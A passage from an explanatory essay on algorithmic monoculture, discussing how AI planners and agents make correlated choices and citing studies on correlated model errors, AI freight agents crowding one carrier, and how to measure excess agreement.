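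This is a good reply about jobs, where one person's rejection makes room for someone else, but it doesn't apply to the grids. If A and B are equally likely to be the planner's favorite, A wins five contracts on average whether or not the regions share a planner. But sharing a planner raises the chance that A wins all ten from one in 1,024 to one in two, and B's survival depends on that chance.

### Evidence from recent AI systems

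Recent evidence suggests that using planners from different companies, an obvious remedy, may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models' answers correlate more with one another than with the truth, and that the problem is worse for larger models and for models from the same company.

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, simulated a freight market in which 50 AI agents chose among 20 carriers every day for 30 days. On the first day, up to 76% of requests went to a single carrier, about 15 times an equal share. GPT, Claude and Gemini agents all favored the same carrier in a given market, but the favorite changed from one simulated market to another, so the agents were probably responding to real differences in price and reliability. Each agent's choice may have been sensible, but one carrier couldn't serve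 them all.

Prices then rose at the crowded carrier, and agents started trying others. Neither mixing models from different companies nor shuffling the list had a clear effect on concentration. Showing the agents how much capacity each carrier had left reduced concentration by a third and doubled the shippers' surplus (the benefit they got beyond what they paid). Regions that commit to a grid for decades can't rely on daily price changes to correct their choices, but they could tell each planner what the others have already chosen.

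Telling copies of one model to give different answers works only partly. Ballestero and colleagues asked people and 16 language models to give answers such as the name of a city, and rewarded them for giving a different answer from their partner. Pairs of people gave the same answer 4% of the time, while pairs of copies of the same model did so 27% of the time. The models did better when told to write a long list of answers and then choose one at random.

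Measuring monoculture requires a baseline too. Models that all answer easy questions correctly will agree a lot even if they share no biases. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalyzed 72 models' answers to about 14,000 questions. Allowing for each question's difficulty removed much of the apparent excess agreement and reversed some of it. But the paper had to estimate difficulty from the same answers, so a mistake that all the models share makes a question look hard. It also proves that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

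If ten planners all chose firm A, one analyst might blame a shared habit, while another might conclude that A was the better firm. The reviewer can protect firm B without settling this, by keeping a running count of the contracts and requiring that some go to B before A has won them all.
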